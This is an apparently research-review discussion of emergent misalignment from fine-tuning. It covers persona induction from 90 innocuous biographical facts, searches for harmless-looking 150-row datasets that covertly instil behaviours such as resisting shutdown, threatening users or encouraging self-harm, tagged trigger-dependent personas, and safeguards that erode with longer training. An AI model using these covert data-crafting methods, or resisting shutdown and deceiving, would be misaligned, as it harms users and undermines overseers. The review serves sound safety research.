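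A comparison at equal exposures would better separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of facts. Training on 45 of the facts for ten epochs and on all 90 for five would give both models 450 exposures. If the two models claimed the identity equally often, repetition could fully replace additional facts, at least in that range. Berczi and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their result shows only that repetition strengthens a persona that 90 facts already support. Ten facts repeated 45 times might not do the same. In prompts, about six facts were enough for Llama to claim the identity half the time, so a small set can contain enough information. Fine-tuning on such a set might still not produce the persona, because a model can memorize ten answers without linking them to one another.

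Fine-tuning also reached a rate of 99%, whereas GPT-4.1 had stalled at about 90% when the facts were in the prompt. That stall can't have come from an identity question that the model always answers as the ordinary assistant, because such a question would have kept the fine-tuned rate below 99% too.

Repetition also made the persona harder to undo. Berczi and colleagues filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers that contradict the persona. This recovered about 68% of the alignment lost to fine-tuning at epoch 2, but about 14% at epoch 5. Each percentage is a fraction of the loss at that checkpoint, and the loss was probably larger at epoch 5. But even if it were three times as large, the absolute recovery would still be smaller than at epoch 2.

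The post describes the later checkpoints as having crystallised, which suggests that the persona hardens in some way. The S-shaped curve from the prompt experiments can produce much of this pattern without any hardening. As an illustration, suppose that the counter-evidence always subtracts three units of log-odds:

| Checkpoint | Identification before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Identification after |
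|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 71% | 0.9 | −2.1 | 11% |
| Epoch 5 | 99% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 83% |

The same push removes most of the persona in the first row and about a sixth of it in the second. The measured recoveries are of alignment, not identification, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern is similar. Once the identification rate is close to 100%, it becomes a poor measure of dose, because further training barely changes it even though the persona may be getting much harder to reverse. A developer comparing heavily trained models would learn more by measuring how much counter-evidence each one can withstand.

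### A search among datasets of 150 rows

Ye and colleagues worked the other way round: they fixed the size of the dataset and searched for content that would change behaviour. They wanted datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but have an effect that a reader would not expect. Their eight target behaviours were:

- speaking as a person from the 19th century
- losing composure when criticized
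- steering people towards academic careers
- siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity
- resisting shutdown
- threatening the user
- encouraging drunk driving
- encouraging self-harm

Each dataset had about 150 prompts with responses. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each one for two epochs, using LoRA with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. That comes to about 300 exposures in 75 steps. The number of exposures is between those of the two GPT-4.1 checkpoints, but the models and learning rates differ too much for a direct comparison.

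Three methods supplied nearly all the datasets:

- **Data evolution.** A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another model writes the rows. The researchers fine-tune on each dataset and score both the target behaviour and how harmless the data looks. The best descriptions survive, and small edits to them fill most of the next generation. With 200 descriptions per generation, 40 generations and eight behaviours, this took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs.
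- **Dataset policy gradient.** A small model learns to rewrite real answers from a question-and-answer collection. It receives a higher reward for a rewrite if training on that rewrite would make in-character answers more probable.
- **Phantom transfer.** A teacher model, instructed to hold the target behaviour, answers ordinary prompts. Filters then remove any answer that mentions the behaviour or hints at it.

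Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 (72%) still produced the target behaviour when a stronger judge model rescored the trained models' answers. The data looks harmless. One dataset consists of everyday questions with no connection to distress, and a judge model rated it as natural as real post-training data, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed the effect. In 63% of trials, they named a behaviour that the dataset did produce, compared with 50% for random guessing, which is often right because most datasets produce several behaviours.

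Only part of the collection consists of examples that jointly suggest a character. Phantom transfer supplied 3,454 of the datasets, more than half. Its answers may carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's instructions, which are quite different from facts that together describe one person. Data evolution, with 2,235 datasets, is closer to the innocuous case because a model writes the rows from a description of their topic and style. The total number of datasets also overstates their variety. For two behaviours, one version of phantom transfer left pools of only 328 and 251 answers, from which the researchers drew every 150-answer dataset. Two random draws from the smaller pool would share about 90 answers.

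The test for an effect is quite easy to pass. A judge marks the answers to 75 to 96 test prompts from 0 to 1, and the elicitation score is the average mark. That score must exceed a floor set by the untuned model's confidence interval, and at least three answers must score above zero. Untuned Qwen3-1.7B never showed the 19th-century persona, so its floor for that behaviour is zero. With 81 test prompts, a dataset could pass with three answers that score 0.2 each, an elicitation score of 0.007. An answer can earn 0.2 just by mentioning a small brass lamp on the bedside.

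Few datasets may have passed that narrowly, but the effects were often small. For the 19th-century persona, self-harm and threats, the candidates from data evolution averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 during the search. On 81 prompts, a score of 0.04 equals about three fully in-character answers. For the other five behaviours, the averages were between 0.16 and 0.22. So 150 natural-looking rows can push a small model some way towards a different era, but the new persona is typically nowhere near as dominant as the Hitler persona was in GPT-4.1. The data also had to be judged harmless, a test the old bird names would fail, and this requirement may have ruled out the datasets with the strongest effects.

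The effects usually carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models and three larger Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset in the collection. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% produced their target behaviour in all five models. The figure was 85% for the 19th-century persona and 55% for drunk driving. When all three automated auditors had predicted a dataset's effect, it transferred to all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when none had.

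Transfer here means only that a model's score exceeded its own floor. The requirement of three answers above zero does not seem to apply. If the other models' floors for the 19th-century persona were also zero, a single answer with a hint of period style would count as transfer, which may partly explain why this persona did so well. The high rates are better evidence that the data determines the direction of the effect than that it determines the size.

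### What 150 rows usually do

A search shows what 150 carefully selected rows can do, but it provides much less evidence about a dataset that a developer happens to collect. Every data-evolution candidate had already passed the first elicitation test, so the survival rate in the second doesn't show how common such datasets are. Dividing the 2,235 survivors by the 190,000 runs would not give a base rate either, because the researchers also discarded datasets that looked unnatural and kept only one per description.

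The other two main methods allow a slightly fairer estimate, because the researchers drew 256 datasets per behaviour from each source without selecting the ones that worked. The pass rate was 43% for dataset policy gradient, and 80% and 89% for the two versions of phantom transfer. But these datasets were still made with a target in mind. In an early experiment on the preference for academia, datasets from trained generators had average scores of 0.095 and 0.156, while rewrites from the same model before training scored 0.04 to 0.05. The untuned model's base rate for that behaviour was below 0.06 under the stronger judge, so the untargeted rewrites may have had no effect.

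A better estimate comes from behaviours that nobody was trying to produce. After the main study, Ye and colleagues expanded the collection to 18 behaviours and made the test stricter, because they had found that ordinary data alone could push a model past some of the floors. A dataset's score must now also be at least three standard deviations above the average of 40 control models, each trained on 150 random rows of real post-training data. The researchers then trained a fresh model on each of 540 data-evolution datasets and measured all 18 behaviours.

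Datasets that reproduced their own target behaviour also produced an average of four others out of 17, or about 24%. Much of this comes from resisting shutdown, endorsing delusions and urging faster AI development, which each appeared with more than half the datasets. Without these three, the average falls to 2.2, or roughly 15% of the remaining behaviours. A small dataset therefore seems to have a fair chance of detectably shifting any given behaviour, even one its makers did not aim for. This estimate is rough because the behaviours are related and every dataset came from a search for some target behaviour.

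Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the increase in resisting shutdown that has little to do with personas. The untuned model often answers such prompts with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and fine-tuning makes it more willing to engage. Random rows of post-training data are an imperfect control for this change in willingness, because they cover many topics in many styles, while each searched dataset has one topic and one author. Single-topic datasets written by the same model without any target behaviour would be a closer match. The searches began with many such datasets, so the comparison would be easy.

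When training was repeated on the same 540 datasets, only 66% again passed the strict test for their own target, and 75% passed the original floor. Chance in training and in sampling the answers was therefore enough to erase a third of the effects, most of them weak to begin with. Old and new scores correlated at 0.96, although differences between the 18 behaviours probably account for some of that correlation. Ye and colleagues note that Betley's group had also seen effects that did not reproduce.

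Some of these failures are a predictable result of selection. A dataset that only just passes was often lucky in its first run, so its next score tends to be lower. Scores fell within the search for the same reason. For each behaviour, the researchers chose the version of the rewriting model that did best on three trial datasets, and the 256 datasets they then drew from it scored lower on average than the three trial datasets. Published examples of harmless datasets with strange effects have usually been through a similar selection, even if no one ran a formal search.

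The choice of model matters at least as much. The old bird names that changed GPT-4.1 had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B, but most of the 19th-century datasets found by the search counted as transferring to Qwen3-8B, even though they had fewer rows and less obvious content. The low threshold probably explains part of this difference, and the search and the training settings may explain the rest.

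Openly harmful data, only a proxy here, also affects different models very differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes fine-tuning models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. Broad misalignment appeared consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters, and models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. That can't be a general size limit, since Nadaf produced broad misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with other harmful data. But a count measured on GPT-4.1 may be a poor guide to how a small open-weight model will behave, even with the same dataset.

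Ye and colleagues did not study dataset size. About a fifth of the data-evolution candidates have between 115 and 149 rows because the model that wrote them sometimes returned too few, but the paper does not compare them with the full-sized ones. Retraining on random halves and quarters of the strongest datasets would be simple. If 40 rows had the same effect as 150, the threshold would be much lower than any dataset size tested in published experiments on innocuous data alone.

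### Scoring errors at low doses

A judge model's false positives also distort small effects the most. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as misaligned. A model that gives misaligned answers 50% of the time would have a measured rate of 52.5%. For a model that does so 1% of the time, the measured rate would be about 6%, and most of that would be error.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post based on a class project at Georgia Tech, shows that such errors occur after benign fine-tuning. The students trained Qwen3-4B separately on five ordinary datasets: medical reasoning, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. Each model trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 32, so it saw 16,000 examples, counting repeats. The students then asked 48 standard questions 15 times each and scored the answers with the judge prompt from earlier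 work on emergent misalignment. Several of the models appeared misaligned.

The students read the answers and found that many had other problems. The fiction model answered serious questions with stories, and it gave a long comic monologue to a user who planned to try scuba diving without training. The finance model gave poor medical advice, and models trained to produce structured output replied to ordinary questions with database queries. The customer-support model cheerfully told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The students attribute this dangerous answer to lost knowledge rather than a hostile character.

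They then described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore answers that merely carried over the data's topic or style. The misalignment rates fell sharply. Only traces remained for the finance and fiction models, and only on certain types of question.

The adjusted prompt may remove too much. The students checked it by reading samples themselves, without independent raters. For example, if a finance model gives careless medical advice, the answer counts under the adjusted prompt as a sign that the model has become a worse adviser. If the model had been trained on deliberately risky financial advice, many papers would count the same answer as evidence of broad misalignment. A single answer often can't show which description is right, so the comparison has to be between models.

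In a reply to the post, Jan Betley wrote that he had tuned the original judge prompt by hand for GPT-4o and had included a separate label for irrelevant code. He thought that whether a paper reports 15% or 5% matters less when the question is only whether misalignment exists, but that errors become crucial when a paper claims one model is more misaligned than another. Every dose curve involves such comparisons, because its models are trained on different amounts of data. If longer training on fiction makes a model's answers more theatrical, a judge that mislabels theatrical answers as misaligned will report misalignment that rises with the dose. Subtracting the untuned model's rate would not remove this error.

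In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, measured loss of ability separately, and scored eight specific behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, rather than misalignment in general. Across eight open-weight models, the controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

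Benign fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to produce false alarms, although the two experiments differ in more than their scoring. Domingues and colleagues trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one twentieth of the students' rate. They also multiplied the LoRA addition by a factor about eleven times as large, so the difference in training strength is smaller than the learning rates suggest. Each model had only one training run per dataset. The choice of judge also remains a problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which rescoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changed the misalignment rate.

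These errors affect the evidence on innocuous data unevenly. Clumsy advice or a literary style can't make a model give the name of Hitler's mother, so the 71% and 99% identification rates are fairly safe from them. The alignment losses at the same checkpoints are less safe, because a model trained on 90 short biographical answers may also write worse answers to unrelated questions. The weak 19th-century effects in the search are probably the most vulnerable, since a few oddly phrased answers could decide whether a dataset passes.

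None of the studies in the table below varied the number of innocuous examples. Berczi and colleagues varied the number of epochs, and the others used one training length per dataset. The last two rows are controls with no persona in the data, so their count is zero.

| Study | Count | Epochs | Model | Measure | Result | Count varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berczi and colleagues | 90 | 2 | GPT-4.1 | Self-identification rate | 71% | No, one value |
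| Berczi and colleagues | 90 | 5 | GPT-4.1 | Self-identification rate | 99% | No, one value |
| Ye and colleagues, search | About 150 | 2 | Qwen3-1.7B | Elicitation score above the floor, with three answers above zero | 6,575 of 9,119 candidates | No, one value |
| Ye and colleagues, transfer | About 150 | 2 | Five Llama and Qwen models | Elicitation score above each model's floor | 72% of datasets in all five (85% for the 19th-century persona) | No, one value |
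| Ye and colleagues, retraining | About 150 | 2 | Qwen3-1.7B | Strict test against ordinary data | 66% of 540 datasets passed again | No, one value |
| *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* | 0 | 500 steps | Qwen3-4B | Misalignment rate, adjusted judge | Traces for finance and fiction | No, control |
| Domingues and colleagues, controls | 0 | 1 | Eight open-weight models | Change in eight misaligned behaviours | Near zero | No, control |

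## Learning rate, epochs and dataset size in controlled sweeps

The most systematic experiments on learning rate, epochs and dataset size use unsafe advice, insecure code or sycophantic answers, so they apply to innocuous data only by analogy. Their datasets are also far larger than the 90 biographical answers or the 208 old bird names. Domingues and colleagues required at least 4,000 examples in each harmful dataset, so that a weak effect would be less likely to result from too little data.

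The analogy is still useful for a question that the experiments with innocuous examples leave open. The number of examples, the number of epochs and the learning rate might each affect a persona differently, or all three might only determine how thoroughly the model learns the data.

### The largest sweep

For *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Olina Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the others. They trained two personas. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, with training data on either medicine or extreme sports. The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes, with training data on either law or medicine. Each trained model then answered questions from its own training domain and others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs, and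 a judge model checked whether each answer fitted the persona.

| Setting | Baseline | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | – | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² |
| Training examples | 2,048 | 2,048 to 6,144 |
| Epochs | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| LoRA rank | All weights trained | 1 to 256, and all weights |

The researchers varied the learning rate on all five models, but varied dataset size, epochs, batch size, weight decay and LoRA rank only on the larger Qwen model. The learning rate ranged over a factor of a million, while the number of examples and the number of epochs each ranged over a factor of three. The results are therefore far more informative about learning rate than about the number of examples. The published settings list a single random seed, so differences between individual runs may partly be due to chance.

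### Persona rates inside and outside the training domain

For every trained model, the researchers compared p_in, the share of answers in the training domain that show the persona, with p_out, the same share in another domain, after converting both rates to probits. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below with probability p. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 98% about 2. Like log-odds, the probit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in the rate can reflect a large change in the model.

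On this scale, the two rates fall close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The intercept, α, sets how often the persona appears outside the training domain when it appears in half of the answers within it. The slope, β, sets how quickly the persona spreads to other domains as the model learns it better. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found similar lines when they compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

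For example, the slope could be 0.6 and the intercept −0.8. The slope is realistic, because Mukherjee and colleagues found values between 0.56 and 0.70 for the spread from medical advice to home repairs, depending on how they judged the answers. The intercept is only illustrative.

| Rate in the training domain | Its probit | Predicted probit elsewhere | Predicted rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
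| 2.3% | −2 | −2.0 | 2.3% |
| 15.9% | −1 | −1.4 | 8.1% |
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.8 | 21.2% |
| 84.1% | 1 | −0.2 | 42.1% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.4 | 65.5% |

In the last step of the table, the rate in the training domain rises by only 14 percentage points, but the rate elsewhere rises by 23. A developer who watched only the training domain would think the model had nearly finished changing, even though the persona was spreading faster than before. With innocuous data, a model that already gives the old name for almost every bird might likewise start answering general questions like a 19th-century writer much more often if training continued.

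The line fits the pooled results well. R² was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of domains in the paper's main figure, so the line accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the outside rates on the probit scale. For medical advice and home repairs, R² was 0.97. The models differed widely in how often they showed the persona, but those with similar rates in the training domain usually had similar rates elsewhere, whatever their family. The fit is good partly because the sweep is wide. The lowest learning rates should barely change a model and higher ones can change it thoroughly, and a line through such widely separated points tends to have a high R² even if it is imprecise in between.

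In a harder test, the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, repeating this for every model and pair of domains. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the unseen model's own average.

The typical error, though, was almost the same for both personas, at about 10 percentage points. R² compares the error with the spread of the rates being predicted, so the same error gives a lower score when those rates vary little. An error of 10 points is small enough to distinguish a persona that appears in 20% of answers from one that appears in 60%, but too large to distinguish 1% from 8%, the range that matters most for weak doses.

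The slope also depends on the persona and sometimes on the model. Rates of sycophancy in other domains were close to the rate in the training domain. When models were trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo and 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. The slope for an innocuous persona would need to be measured separately, since neither of these personas gives much guidance about it.

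The intercept depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers rescored about 547,000 of the same answers using the rules from the original emergent misalignment work, the share counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The relation was still nearly linear, so its form seems more reliable than any particular rate.

All the domains for the unsafe persona also involve requests for advice, which probably makes spreading easier. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the topic of a prompt from the task by training models on harmful answers that combined one of three topics (medicine, finance or sports) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization). Misalignment spread fairly evenly across topics but much less evenly across tasks, and it was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training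 data. A line fitted between two kinds of advice may therefore overestimate how much a persona spreads to tasks such as summarization.

### Where dataset size falls on the line

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on between 2,048 and 6,144 examples of unsafe medical advice. For each of the five other domains, they plotted the rate of unsafe advice against the rate in medicine, and a single line fitted all the dataset sizes with an R² of at least 0.9. If one model reaches a 70% rate in medicine with 2,048 examples and a high learning rate, and another reaches it with 6,144 examples and a lower learning rate, the line for cooking predicts about the same rate of unsafe cooking advice from both.

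More examples can still move a model further along the line, just as a higher learning rate can. But within this range, extra examples don't make the persona spread more widely for a given level of learning in the training domain.

The sweep starts at 2,048 examples, far more than the innocuous experiments used. A model that merely memorized ten biographical answers would have a high rate on the trained questions but a rate close to zero elsewhere, far below a line fitted to larger datasets. The sweep could not reveal this failure. Extending it down to 50, 100 and 500 examples would show whether the line still fits at small counts.

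Settings that limit the size of the weight changes made little difference either. Across the five other domains, switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the slope by at most 0.13, and so did varying the weight decay. Training only the last three layers of the larger Qwen model, however, lowered the slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, by a median of 0.28.

A direct comparison of rates supports this. The researchers paired runs that trained only the last three layers with runs that trained only the first three, choosing pairs with nearly the same rate in the training domain. Where that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers gave a lower rate outside that domain in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered. So a developer can sometimes teach a narrow behaviour with less spread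 by choosing which layers to train, but adjusting the ordinary training settings doesn't seem to achieve this.

### Training loss as a summary of dose

If different settings lead to the same degree of learning, a single number might summarize them. The persona rate in the training domain works poorly for this once it approaches 100%, but training loss can keep falling after that point. Training loss also reflects the combined effect of the learning rate, the number of epochs and the number of examples.

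Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, broad misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss raised misalignment by about the same amount. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 would matter about as much as a fall from 2.0 to 1.0. Late training can therefore still change the model considerably, even when the loss is already low and its curve looks almost flat.

No learning-rate schedule they tried gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same loss, which suggests that this summary is fairly complete. The learning rate decayed smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles, though some runs had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than others.

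On a set of 24 questions, the largest such difference was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it was at most about 4 points. Most of the apparent advantage of particular schedules was therefore noise from the small question set. All the runs used LoRA on one model and one dataset, so they provide little evidence about more drastic changes to training.

The loss also predicted some kinds of misalignment better than others. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects (about 71% of the variance) but 0.51 on 200 everyday user questions (about 26%), probably because everyday questions give the model fewer chances to show misalignment. With at least one model, Microsoft's Phi-4, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, after which it could no longer be used to tell checkpoints apart.

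Loss values are comparable only within a dataset. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets made the models more misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a stronger effect. The effect of the upvoted answers may partly reflect the scoring errors that can follow any benign fine-tuning.

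With very small datasets, memorization alone can bring the training loss close to zero, so the loss on held-out facts, such as ten further details of the same person's life, would be more informative. If the model assigns a higher probability to those details after training on the others, it has learned something about the person beyond the facts it was trained on.

### Misalignment that appears late

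*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein, seems to contradict the straight line. They trained models for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, saved checkpoints along the way and compared each one with a model trained on secure code. Seven runs became significantly misaligned. In those runs, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task, on average, by the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure-code model. In both runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, this last checkpoint came at step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 examples.

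Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned at 0.03 times the default rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, but the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. On the straight-line account, weaker spread should come with weaker learning of the task, but here task performance barely fell.

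The ceiling on the task measure could explain much of this. Suppose a lower learning rate reduces the rate of insecure code from 99.9% to 97.6%. On the probit scale, that is a drop of about 1.1, almost as large as the difference between 86% and 50%. With a slope of 0.6, it would cut a misalignment rate of 20% to about 7%. A developer would see almost no loss on the task and a two-thirds reduction in misalignment, even though both models lie on the same line. The comparison is loose because Schreiber and Goldstein reported average alignment scores, but it shows that the two papers' results can be consistent.

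The statistical test may also make the onset look later and sharper than it is. The researchers scored 720 answers from each model and labeled a checkpoint safe if it did not differ significantly from the secure version. A checkpoint labeled safe could already have a small effect that became detectable only as it grew.

By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, after learning only 39% of the task on average. No run could keep 90% of the task performance without becoming misaligned. Many of the alignment questions concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice addresses directly and insecure code does not. The delay therefore depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. For models trained on the biographical answers, this would mean that answers about identity should change early and answers about values later.

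Some side effects in the coding runs came early. In two runs, the models became less truthful when they had learned only 0% and 6% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that these models learned something general, such as deceptiveness, which also leads them to write insecure code. A single curve for how much the model has learned would not show this, because two runs on the same data can learn the general and narrow behaviours in a different order.

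Earlier work had reported that misalignment can appear suddenly. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a 2025 study by Edward Turner and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with rank-1 LoRA, the narrowest possible addition to the weights, learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a short span of training steps. The transition was visible in the trained weights as well as in the behaviour, so it can't be fully explained by an S-shaped curve, which can make a steady internal change look sudden when only the rate of misalignment is measured. But ordinary fine-tuning changes many directions at once, which could make the transition more gradual.

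Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes the model to change at each step. The loss of alignment came last, after changes in style and persona had peaked, and made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. If innocuous data changes behaviour in the same order, a developer who tests only for misalignment will notice a new persona late.

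### Misalignment that returns with longer training

More epochs can also undo a protection that works in a short run. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 0% before training. They then identified 20 internal features that raised or lowered misalignment when changed directly, and added a training penalty for moving these features in the harmful direction.

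With a moderate penalty, the misalignment rate after one epoch fell to 21%, and the model gave incorrect financial advice about as often as before. The strongest penalty lowered the rate to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one containing the features worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. Like training only the last layers, the penalty let the model learn the task with less of the usual spread in behaviour.

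Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs of training, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers stayed frozen, so getting around the penalty did not require changes to those layers. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the retrained model again, they found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment. Adding those features to the penalty kept the misalignment rate lower. Their explanation is that the first 20 features covered only some of the routes to the same behaviour, and the model learned others during longer training.

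A result after one epoch therefore can't establish that a safeguard will hold after five. Training on the financial data reinforced bad advice at every step, so each additional epoch kept pushing against the penalty. An innocuous dataset might push less once the model has memorized the answers, because the remaining corrections become very small. A suppressed persona would then return more slowly, but the experiment doesn't show how much more slowly.

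### Repeated examples and new ones

Most of these results suggest that learning rate, epochs and batch size are different ways to reach the same degree of learning. Dataset size behaves the same way between about 2,000 and 6,000 examples. At smaller sizes, the number of distinct examples seems to have a separate effect.

In the 2025 paper that introduced emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues compared models trained on 500 and on 6,000 distinct examples of insecure code, with the number of training steps held equal. At the same batch size, this means about twelve passes over the smaller set for each pass over the larger one. The models trained on 500 examples were less misaligned, so repeating examples did not fully make up for having fewer distinct ones.

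In the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues, repetition did nearly replace variety, but even the smaller set had 5,000 marked lists. The two results are compatible if repetition works well until a set becomes too small to convey the general pattern. A few thousand examples may teach most of what a larger set would, whereas a model trained on 500 pieces of code may learn more of their particular details. The tasks differ so much that the threshold could be almost anywhere below 5,000, and it probably depends on how much each example reveals.

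Extra training also stops increasing the shift once the model has learned what it can from the data. Askin and colleagues trained student models on a misaligned teacher's harmless-looking answers, which are closer to innocuous data than the training sets in the other experiments here. Under supervised fine-tuning, the students' misalignment levelled off by the second epoch and varied little across learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. A teacher's influence may work differently from a set of clues about one person, but the early plateau suggests that doubling the exposures won't always produce a larger shift.

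A developer can therefore treat learning rate and epochs as roughly interchangeable only while the dataset, the trained layers and any added penalty stay the same. Even then, some models, such as OLMo, don't follow the common trend. Extra examples have been shown to act like extra training only in datasets much larger than the 90 biographical answers. Epoch checkpoints on those answers showed that repetition strengthens the persona, but the insecure code results give reason to expect that 45 answers repeated twice as often would produce a weaker persona than the full 90.

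## Innocuous examples mixed into ordinary fine-tuning data

Developers usually fine-tune on data from several sources, so examples that jointly suggest a persona would normally be a small part of the total. The best-known test of this situation mixes 90 biographical answers with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the persona appears only on prompts with a cue from the training data. Much less evidence exists on mixtures without such a cue, and it covers only one share of persona-suggesting examples.

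### Ninety answers among 3,000 others

Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the published mixture. When a test prompt included the formatting instruction from the 90 biographical questions, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Betley's group had already found that without the instruction, a model trained on this mixture calls itself ChatGPT and behaves normally. Dubiński and colleagues also saw nothing unusual without the instruction when they used a variant of the mixture.

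In a summary of the original work, Clarke and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the same 90 examples alone produced the persona even without the formatting instruction. Adding 3,000 ordinary answers therefore made the persona depend on that instruction.

The formatting instruction confounds this test of dilution because it lets the model separate the two kinds of data, so the ordinary answers barely compete with the persona. The topics also differ, so even without the instruction the model could limit the persona to personal questions. Because only one mixing ratio was tested, it's also unclear whether 300 ordinary answers would have had the same effect, or whether 30,000 would have weakened the persona on formatted prompts too.

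The variant shows how much the 31% depends on the test prompt. Dubiński and colleagues kept the data, epochs and batch size the same but trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, inoculation prompting, gives the model an innocent reason for odd answers during training and is meant to keep it from giving them elsewhere. When the researchers tested without the system prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, even with the formatting instruction. When they tested with it, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed.

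All these tests used the same number and share of biographical answers, with the same number of exposures, but the rate ranged from about 0% to nearly 100%, depending on how closely the test prompt matched the training prompts. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial fraction of answers. Misalignment increased less, from 6% without the system prompt to 13% with it.

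### Counter-evidence in a tagged model

Berczi and colleagues built a similar model by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts, marked with tags, mixed with answers GPT-4.1 had written itself. On tagged questions, the model gave Hitler's details 60% of the time. That is nearly double the earlier 31%, but the choice of questions could explain most of the gap. Four of the five identity questions ask for a birthplace, a birth year or a parent's name, which are closer to the training facts than the model's own name. The average would be 60% if the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers to the name question and his details in 67% of answers to the other four.

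The same team's untagged model, trained on the facts alone, reached 99% on these questions. The filler may not explain the difference, because the models also differ in their tags, and the post doesn't report how much filler the tagged model had or how many epochs it trained for.

The researchers then filled the prompt with assistant answers that contradict the persona, as they had with the untagged model. Identification on tagged questions fell from 60% to 0% when these answers carried the tags, but rose to 72% when they didn't.

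The fall is far too large to be noise. If each rate comes from 100 answers, the true rate after tagged counter-evidence is probably below 4%, so the tagged answers probably subtracted at least 3.5 units of log-odds. The rise is much less certain. With 100 answers per condition, a 12-point gap would appear about 7% of the time even if the untagged answers had no effect, and probably more often, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent.

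Berczi and colleagues take both results as a sign that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged prompts. Complete separation explains the fall but not the rise, since it predicts that untagged answers would change nothing. If the rise is real, the untagged answers may have made it clearer that the tag distinguishes the two cases. The question-and-answer layout may instead simply have acted as a cue by resembling the training data, as a few assistant answers seemed to do in their lightly trained untagged models.

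All of this counter-evidence was in the prompt, and Berczi and colleagues list counter-examples in the training data as future work. If training follows the same pattern, a developer who adds untagged counter-examples would protect ordinary prompts but leave the tagged persona in place. Tagged counter-examples might remove it, but the developer would have to notice the tag before writing them.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

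Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* for why some learned behaviours stay within their training context and others spread. They suppose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, which also influences answers in other contexts. Training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so the new behaviour appears almost everywhere. Training in a distant context mainly changes something specific to that context.

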